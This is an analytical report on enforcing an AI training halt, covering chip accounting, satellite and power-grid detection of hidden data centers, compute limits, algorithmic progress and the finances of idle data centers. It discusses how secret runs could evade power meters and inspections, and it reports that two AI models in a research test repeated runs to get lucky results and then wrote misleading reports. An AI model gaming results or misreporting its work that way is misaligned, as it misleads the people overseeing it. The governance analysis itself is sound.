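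American export controls give some idea of how often chip records fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The central assumption is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of diverted chips, but the true share could be from 10% to 80%.

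Customs records can reveal some of the missing trade. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Under a treaty, inspectors would have more access than American officials have now, because the importing country would have promised to cooperate. This access would help against private smugglers, but less so if the importing country's government were buying the chips.

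### Satellite images and electricity data

A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and usually needs large cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that level. The test used a small sample and did not cover deliberate concealment. They think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out a hidden one.

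Satellites can also detect pollution from power plants. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) uses a NASA instrument to measure emissions from the gas plant that supplies SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis with about 770,000 AI chips. The method works only for sites that burn fuel nearby, and the instrument covers North America, so inspectors would need a different one for China.

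Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that 16 H100s (the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters) and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. AI training also runs day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In one set of measured buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% drew power as steadily as a training site does. A utility could flag such buildings for a visit.

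Utilities have detected hidden electricity use before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility BC Hydro compared the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

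Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about finding small sites this way because millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. Parshall's analysis is probably the better guide within one country because it is more detailed and makes good use of the pattern of consumption. But Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the data, so the method should work better against an American company that breaks American law than against a government that controls its own utilities.

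### Inspections and power meters

Where electricity data are inconclusive, inspectors would have to visit sites. Even random visits can expose a large run if it uses many small sites. Parshall considers a two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 131 sites, hidden among about 235,000 possible locations. Each random visit has a 0.056% chance of finding one of the sites, so about 5,400 visits over the two years, or 2,700 a year, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the US workplace safety regulator makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

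Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. To catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 13 sites, inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year. These figures assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If half of those visits failed, inspectors would need to make twice as many.

Inspectors would also have to check declared data centers. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests inspecting data centers during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms, and collecting documents from suppliers of specialised equipment.

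A power meter could then help show what the declared chips are doing. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Serving customers doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings that contained no large training run. At that rate, a data center with no large training run would set off nearly three false alarms a day.

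Combining recordings over a whole day works better. Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 87% of runs this way, even against the most effective disguise they tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 1,000 sites would still get about one false alarm a day. The disguise also made training take roughly two to four times as much compute. These results are promising, but they come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm.

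### Devices on chips and human sources

A chip could show roughly where it is by replying to servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is close. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so the method can be trusted only as far as that key is protected. A more ambitious device would add a secure processor that records what is in the chip's memory or limits which other chips it can connect to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research.

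Whistleblowers and spies can report things that no instrument measures, such as the purpose of a project. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. A large secret project would need many technicians and electricians as well as researchers, any of whom might report it. But secrets can last a long time even when many people know them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

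### What 200,000 missing chips could train

Suppose an inspectorate knows that factories have made ten million H100s and can't account for 2% of them. An H100 can perform up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Assume that training uses 40% of this speed. Six months is about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds, so the missing 200,000 chips could complete a run of

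200,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 1.58 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

With 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but half as fast, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁷. (The earlier calculation for 16 chips under the MIRI draft used the 16-bit speed.)

The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. In six months, the missing chips could complete a run five times as large. However, Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers rarely publish how much compute they used for newer models. If the largest runs have kept growing about fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds since 2020, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. In that case, the missing chips could do half of a current frontier run in the same six months.

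| Share of chips missing | Number of chips | Largest run in six months (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Time to match Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | A quarter | 2 years |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 times | 5 months |
| 2% | 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 times | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 25 times | 1 week |

Inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of the chips to rule out a secret training run the size of Grok 4's within six months. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder to enforce through chip records alone, since 80 missing chips could reach it in six months.

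But some of the missing chips will have broken, some records will be wrong, and the rest may belong to hundreds of unconnected buyers, so missing chips don't prove that there is a secret run. The calculation assumes that all 200,000 work and that one project controls them. At a single site, they would draw about 325 MW with cooling, by Parshall's estimate of power use, which is over 30 times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Splitting them among many smaller sites would give random inspections more chances to find one. A secret run of this size would therefore be risky for a government that had admitted inspectors. Inspectors would find it harder to catch the run within the five weeks it would need to match Grok 4.

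*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if developers keep getting better at splitting training runs across many sites, inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade.

### Who could keep training outside a US-led halt?

A US halt could cover the foreign data centers of American cloud companies if Congress wrote the law that way. China would be the main gap in coverage.

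Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI was using. China's total is ten times the number in the missing-chips example, so it has enough hardware for very large training runs, even though many companies share that hardware and also need it to serve customers.

Chinese developers still depend heavily on foreign chips. Only two of the notable models built exclusively in China by 2025 used Chinese chips for training, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years, because software for Chinese chips is unreliable and export controls make large-scale production more expensive.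 If the United States tightened its controls during a halt, China's progress would probably slow, but it would not stop.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open-weight model took to match a score that a closed model had already reached. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and on 3 December the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, and a US halt would probably cover Amazon.

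The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai, in the lead. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2. It had previously measured six to ten months, so the gap may be narrowing.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to general ability.

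| Source | What it measures | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

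### Why a three-month gap could take a year to close

These comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies reportedly keep for internal use, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models is probably larger. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but outsiders can't measure the difference.

The gap also reflects how fast Chinese developers can follow American ones. They can read American research, hire people who know the methods and train on the answers of American models. If American developers stopped, the existing papers and models would remain useful for a while, but there would be fewer new ideas to copy.

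*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect. The follower's monthly progress is the sum of its own research and a fixed fraction, about 11%, of the capability gap between it and the leader. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months to catch up. With the same numbers but nothing to learn from the leader, it would need about 20 months.

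Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario in which AI has already automated machine learning engineering, so they are not estimates for China today. But the mechanism is plausible, so a three-month gap between released models doesn't show that China could pass a halted United States in three months. Given this and Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months, it is reasonable to expect that if the United States halted and China did not, Chinese developers would take the lead after three months to a year.

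If China joined the halt, Scher and colleagues think the next competitor could reach the frontier in a couple of years. It might get there sooner if it started from a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can already download. It would still need many chips to go further, and the United States and China could make those much harder to buy.

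## How far could AI advance under a training limit?

If governments stopped developers from increasing training compute but did nothing else, AI would probably keep improving at roughly half its usual pace. A stricter limit, set at a tenth of the compute used in today's largest runs, would delay progress for longer, but better methods could probably bring new models up to today's level within one to two years. Restricting research into those methods would slow progress much more, though research would be far harder to monitor than large training runs.

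### What developers could still do

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer has just trained a model with five times that much. The developer can keep using the model and can train smaller ones. Whether it can also improve the existing model depends on how the treaty counts compute. If only pretraining counts, the developer can add as much reinforcement learning as it likes. If each run counts separately, it can split the work into several runs below the limit. The treaty could close both gaps by counting all the compute ever spent on a model. But the existing model is already over the limit, so the developer couldn't train it any further, including to refuse dangerous requests.

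Further training can improve a model substantially. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that single improvements made after pretraining are usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. AI can do some of this work itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one OpenAI model ran the post-training of another after a brief prompt, although an OpenAI employee later qualified the story.

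Halden could also use more computing power on each question by letting its model reason for longer or compare many attempts. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. A training limit might slow that fall, since new models account for part of it, but wouldn't affect the better chips that also contribute. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

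### How better methods wear down a limit

Researchers combine compute and methods in a single number called effective compute. It is the training compute multiplied by how much more efficient methods have become since a chosen starting date. If a limit holds training compute at *C* and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, effective compute after *t* years is

*C* × *g*ᵗ.

If the limit is one tenth of the compute used at the frontier when the limit began, new models match the old frontier once *g*ᵗ = 10, which takes ln 10 / ln *g* years. That is about 2.1 years if *g* is 3, and one year if *g* is 10. For any other limit, the 10 becomes the old frontier's compute divided by the limit. For the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that ratio is about 5,000 if the old frontier is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the largest runs may have reached by December 2026.

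| Yearly improvement in methods (*g*) | Time to match the old frontier from one tenth | From one 5,000th | Share of usual progress if training compute stops growing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.09 | 27 years | 99 years | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 12 years | 30% |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 7.8 years | 41% |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 4.8 years | 53% |
| 10 | 1 year | 3.7 years | 59% |
| 50 | 7 months | 2.2 years | 71% |

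A stricter limit lasts longer, but not in proportion to its strictness. The draft's limit is 500 times stricter than a limit at one tenth of the frontier, but it lasts less than four times as long at any given *g*.

The last column compares progress with and without a freeze. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so without a freeze effective compute grows by a factor of 5*g* a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute improves models by about the same amount, the share of progress that continues during a freeze is ln(*g*) / ln(5*g*). A year-long freeze would therefore delay the frontier by about seven months if *g* is 3, and by about five if *g* is 10.

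New models might catch up with the old frontier sooner than the formula predicts, because developers could train them on the answers of larger models that already exist, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

Under a training limit, new models might reach the old frontier quickly and then improve more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, developers with little compute can catch up by copying rivals or learning from their models, but can overtake them only by improving methods and data faster. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period studied, while advances at the frontier came mainly from more compute.

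### How fast do methods improve?

Epoch AI has compiled estimates of *g* by Ho and colleagues, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by Scher. It also draws on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests. All four sources mainly measure pretraining.

| Estimate | Central value of *g* | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
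| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because developers publish little about their training compute, and because models soon reach top scores on most benchmarks. Comparing individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, methods would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

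Even a precise figure for past progress might not apply under a limit, because some methods help more as training runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Switching to the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times larger. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as compute grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that methods became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The 2.6-fold gain is about 9% a year, the lowest value in the table of catch-up times.

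Progress under a limit would probably be much faster than 9% a year. The LSTM comparison extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it omits post-training. Epoch AI also points out that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Researchers would also adapt to a limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute. In that case, better methods help only until *A* reaches *T*, so a fixed limit on training compute would eventually stop progress. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a limit, they would have more reason to look for methods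 that work well within it.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little between measurements, so its growth would hardly inflate their figures. Davidson is guessing at what companies do and asks them to publish the data. For now, a *g* of 3 to 10 seems reasonable for the first year or two of a limit. It could fall later if developers run out of improvements that work at the permitted size.

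### Are AI agents speeding up research?

AI agents could push *g* the other way. After spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, METR staff estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. But outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

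A rough conversion shows how much *g* depends on the exact speed-up. If *g* was 3 and training compute grew fivefold a year, effective compute grew 15-fold a year. Doubling that pace would mean 15², or 225-fold, growth a year. If training compute still grew fivefold, *g* would have risen to 45. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, *g* would have risen only to about 9.

Some of the acceleration may come from more computing power for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. If AI doubles the labor but compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. If compute doubles too, the rate of progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips, and that accounting for this cuts AI's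 share of the acceleration to below half. A limit on large training runs wouldn't prevent a company from giving its researchers more chips, and might free some for experiments.

AI is less impressive at inventing methods without human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training technique. It compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique, apparently copied from older methods, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a better result by chance, then wrote misleading reports. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper describing the human method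 did better but still didn't match its results.

The test covers only one invention, and newer models have since overtaken both models that had to invent a method. It also doesn't contradict METR's finding, because agents can speed up research by writing code and running experiments even if people have most of the good ideas. OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI has probably raised *g* at the leading developers, and existing models could keep doing this work during a halt.

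### Could governments restrict the research itself?

Finke (2026) says in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that limiting training compute alone would not pause AI development, because data and methods would keep improving. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that advances the frontier. Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, but does not decide exactly which research the ban should cover.

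| What governments would watch | Examples of measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, spying, searches at short notice | A project may need few people and chips |
| Known developers | Resident auditors, AI review of code, registration of research plans | Staff could trick the AI reviewer or work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | Review of training code, monitoring of what models are doing | Hidden chips escape the checks |
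| Spread of capable models and methods | Better security, limits on publication | Well-resourced states could probably steal them |

Some of these measures have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Others need years of development. An AI reviewer could look for forbidden work without showing trade secrets to human inspectors, but the inspectors would need proof that nobody had manipulated the reviewer and that it had seen all the code.

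Research is easier to police when it needs large experiments and rare experts. Many ideas that work in small trials fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need a lot of compute. If inspectors reviewed all training on declared chips, a secret team might discover a better method but could not use it in a large declared data center without risking exposure. The small pool of skilled researchers would also make enforcement easier, as would the threat of prison. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress in methods slowed to a tenth of its usual pace, matching the old frontier with one tenth of the compute would take 21 years at an original *g* of 3, or 10 years at an original *g* of 10.

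Scher calls that estimate speculative. Early experiments can be very small. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop, few enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft.

Hidden data centers are the hardest problem for enforcing a training limit, especially once AI can do the research. Until then, a secret project needs both chips and experts, and an expert might reveal it. A capable model removes the need for experts, and anyone can copy it. Governments could try to restrict which models run on each chip, but nobody can yet reliably determine the upper limit of a model's abilities.

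A less drastic option is to limit the compute that companies use for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work, classify which work improves capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In their example, the share of compute used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and more chips serve customers. In the model Tadepalli uses, that cut would slow progress in methods to about 58% of its previous pace if labor stayed the same. The actual effect could be larger, because Dean and Larsen's limit would also cover AI agents doing the research.

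Companies already have some of the necessary data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute. But a company could evade a limit by labelling capabilities research as safety work or by using computers outside the audit. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

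### Lowering the limit over time

Governments could instead lower the compute limit as methods improve. To keep effective compute constant, they would have to divide the original limit by *g*ᵗ after *t* years. A limit that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years if *g* is 3, and to 10²³ if *g* is 10. Developers released 42 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023, so a limit of 10²³ would forbid training that dozens of companies and universities could already do. Many would want to train models for ordinary purposes such as translation, customer service or scientific research. Even with an exemption for narrow applications, like the one in the MIRI draft, governments would still have to decide which small general-purpose models to allow, because these can be useful for both harmless and dangerous work.

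Enforcement would also become more intrusive, because inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if *g* is 3, training that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

Governments would also have to choose a schedule without knowing *g*. If they assumed 3 and the true value was 10, the effective compute allowed under the limit would grow 11-fold in two years. The opposite error would forbid many runs that posed no new danger. Governments could correct the limit by testing what newly trained models can do. But lowering it would not affect models people already have, or stop people from building better tools around those models and running them for longer.

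## Would idle data centers and sunk investment break a halt?

Idle data centers probably would not break a halt of a few months. Developers could switch many of their training chips to serving customers, and the richest companies could afford the losses on the rest. Companies that need the construction boom to continue, including chip makers, smaller cloud companies and their lenders, are a greater threat to a halt. They could lose orders or loan payments even if every existing chip stayed busy, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for training to resume.

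### How much money companies have committed

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Most of that went to data centers. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows down.

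This spending has used up much of the four companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, which is the money left from operations after capital spending, fell 70% from the year before to $62 billion in the year to September. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

The companies have also promised to spend much more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Anthropic's commitments are very large for its size. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) draws on the S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or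 as much as $750 billion if chip leases count, and it owes much of this whether or not it uses the computers. Its own customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases by June, and many can leave at short notice.

Outside investors increasingly pay for the hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's expansion: $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips (TPUs) and about $15.2 billion for five data centers.

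### Why money already spent still matters

A sunk cost is money that has been spent and can't be recovered, and a rational decision about the future should ignore it. Suppose a company has already built a $50 billion data center when the government considers a halt. That money is gone whether or not the government orders one, so the government should compare the danger a halt would avoid with the useful work the data center could otherwise do during that time.

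Halden's executives face a different problem, because the company borrowed to build the site and must make loan payments every month. If it can't pay, the lender loses money, and if it cancels its next order, the chip maker loses money too. Halden, the lender and the chip maker would each gain from an early end to the halt, even if the halt were good for the country. They are also few and well organised, while the people a halt protects are spread across the whole population.

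### What an idle site would lose

If $35 billion of Halden's $50 billion went on chips, and the company writes off their value evenly over five years, the chips lose about $580 million a month, or $3.5 billion over six idle months.

These round numbers are close to real costs. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI site costs about $41 billion and that chips and other computing equipment account for roughly two-thirds of that, or $28 billion. Halden's site would therefore draw about 1.2 gigawatts. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb attributes 30% to 50% of a typical data center's cost to physical and electrical infrastructure, so the equipment's share could be as low as half.

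The useful life of the chips is harder to establish. Alphabet writes off servers and network equipment over about six years, and Anthropic's TPU leases last five. According to Weiss Ratings' *AI's Buildout Has a Collateral Problem*, the investor Michael Burry has accused large cloud companies of understating depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by overestimating how long their chips will be useful. Burry had a financial interest in the argument, because he was betting against Nvidia's shares at the time. But the credit rating agency KBRA, in *AI Compute Financings*, also warns that chips can become economically obsolete well before they wear out, while a building with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades.

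| Site | Value of equipment | Written off over | Loss per month | Loss over six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halden's | $35 billion | 5 years | $580 million | $3.5 billion |
| One gigawatt | $28 billion | 6 years | $390 million | $2.3 billion |
| One gigawatt | $28 billion | 5 years | $470 million | $2.8 billion |
| One gigawatt | $28 billion | 3 years | $780 million | $4.7 billion |

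The owner would also owe interest. Most of the debt for Anthropic's TPUs carries 5.75% annual interest, and at that rate $28 billion of debt costs about $800 million over six months. Switching off the site would save about $260 million in electricity, at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

Depreciation is only a rough measure of what a halt costs, because chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. It is the amount a site must earn to pay for its chips, and a site in high demand would earn more.

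These losses are large for a single site but modest for the biggest companies. Servers and network equipment account for about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure. If the same share applied to all of the four companies' capital spending in 2026, they would have bought about $475 billion of such equipment that year. Assuming the equipment lasts six years, leaving all of it idle for six months would cost about $40 billion. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value on one day in October, after its earnings disappointed investors. Shareholders would therefore probably care much more about a halt's effect on future growth than about idle chips.

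### Would the chips really stand idle?

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Research accounted for about 80% of the total, compared with roughly half at OpenAI at the end of 2025. A halt to frontier training would affect only part of this research, because smaller experiments could continue.

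Developers could switch most of the affected chips to serving customers, since training and serving use the same kinds of chips. Much of a training site's expensive network would go unused, because a large training run needs very fast connections between tens of thousands of chips, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question. Engineers would have to load the finished models and adapt the software, which is far quicker than building new capacity.

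Demand was strong enough in late 2026 to use many of these chips. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it needed the capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In October Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". OpenAI's shortage is limited evidence, because cheaper plans stayed open and the shortage came soon after the release of Astra, the kind of release a halt would prevent.

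Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how long customer demand would take to use the chips freed by a halt. The company's spending on serving customers grew to 2.35 times its earlier level in a year. If a halt freed a third of its research compute, the company would have about 2.3 times as much compute for customers as before ((2.4 + 3.2) ÷ 2.4), and demand growing at the same rate would take about a year to use it. If the halt freed all of its research compute, demand would take almost two years.

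Lower prices could attract enough customers to put the idle chips to use sooner. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, nearly seven times what it spent on the computing that served customers, so it could cut prices a lot and still cover the cost of running its models. But new chips would keep arriving during the halt. Lenders are releasing the money for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as the equipment arrives, and they expect to have paid out $24 billion by summer 2027. A developer with more unused chips each month would be increasingly tempted to train with them.

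### Would customers keep paying for the same models?

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. Companies often take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so the use of existing models could grow for a long time without better ones.

Losing customers to a better model is mainly a danger when a developer pauses alone. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, much more slowly than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to customers who disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's, but a coordinated halt would stop both developers. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if AI did not help it build better AI, which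 is also a claim about competition.

Developers outside the halt would continue to compete. If Chinese open-weight models caught up, customers could pay any cloud company to run them, and American developers would have to cut their prices. Data center owners would suffer less than developers, because running the Chinese models would also require chips.

More efficient software could also leave chips idle. Meta told investors that it expects its Muse service to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If that gain came entirely from needing less computing power, people would have to use Muse more than ten times as much to keep the same chips busy.

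Demand would probably hold up through a halt of six months to a year, but it might grow too slowly to satisfy lenders and investors. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that, to pay for what it has promised to buy, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." So the company would be under pressure even if its revenue held steady during a halt. Its cash gives it some time. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough for more than five years of computing at the rate it paid in early 2026, though its contracts imply much larger bills ahead.

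### Who would lose most

| Group | What it could lose | What would soften the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Growth from new models, while computing bills continue | Sales of existing models |
| Large cloud companies | Growth in rentals to developers | Lower spending on new data centers |
| Smaller cloud companies | Rent from a few big tenants | Little |
| Chip makers | Orders for new chips | Demand for chips that serve customers |
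| Lenders | Interest and repayments | Guarantees from suppliers |
| Utilities | Sales to planned data centers | Demand from other users |
| Local governments | Tax revenue | Less conflict over electricity and land |

Large cloud companies might not fight a halt very hard. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria says that if progress slowed, these companies would "stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their spending would fall while revenue kept growing. Amazon's cash flow similarly surged when it stopped building so many warehouses after the pandemic.

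Luria's argument is plausible, but Alphabet's $924 billion in purchase commitments suggest that stopping would take the company years or require renegotiating with suppliers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, warns that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. A halt that reduced profits before the companies could cut spending would increase that risk.

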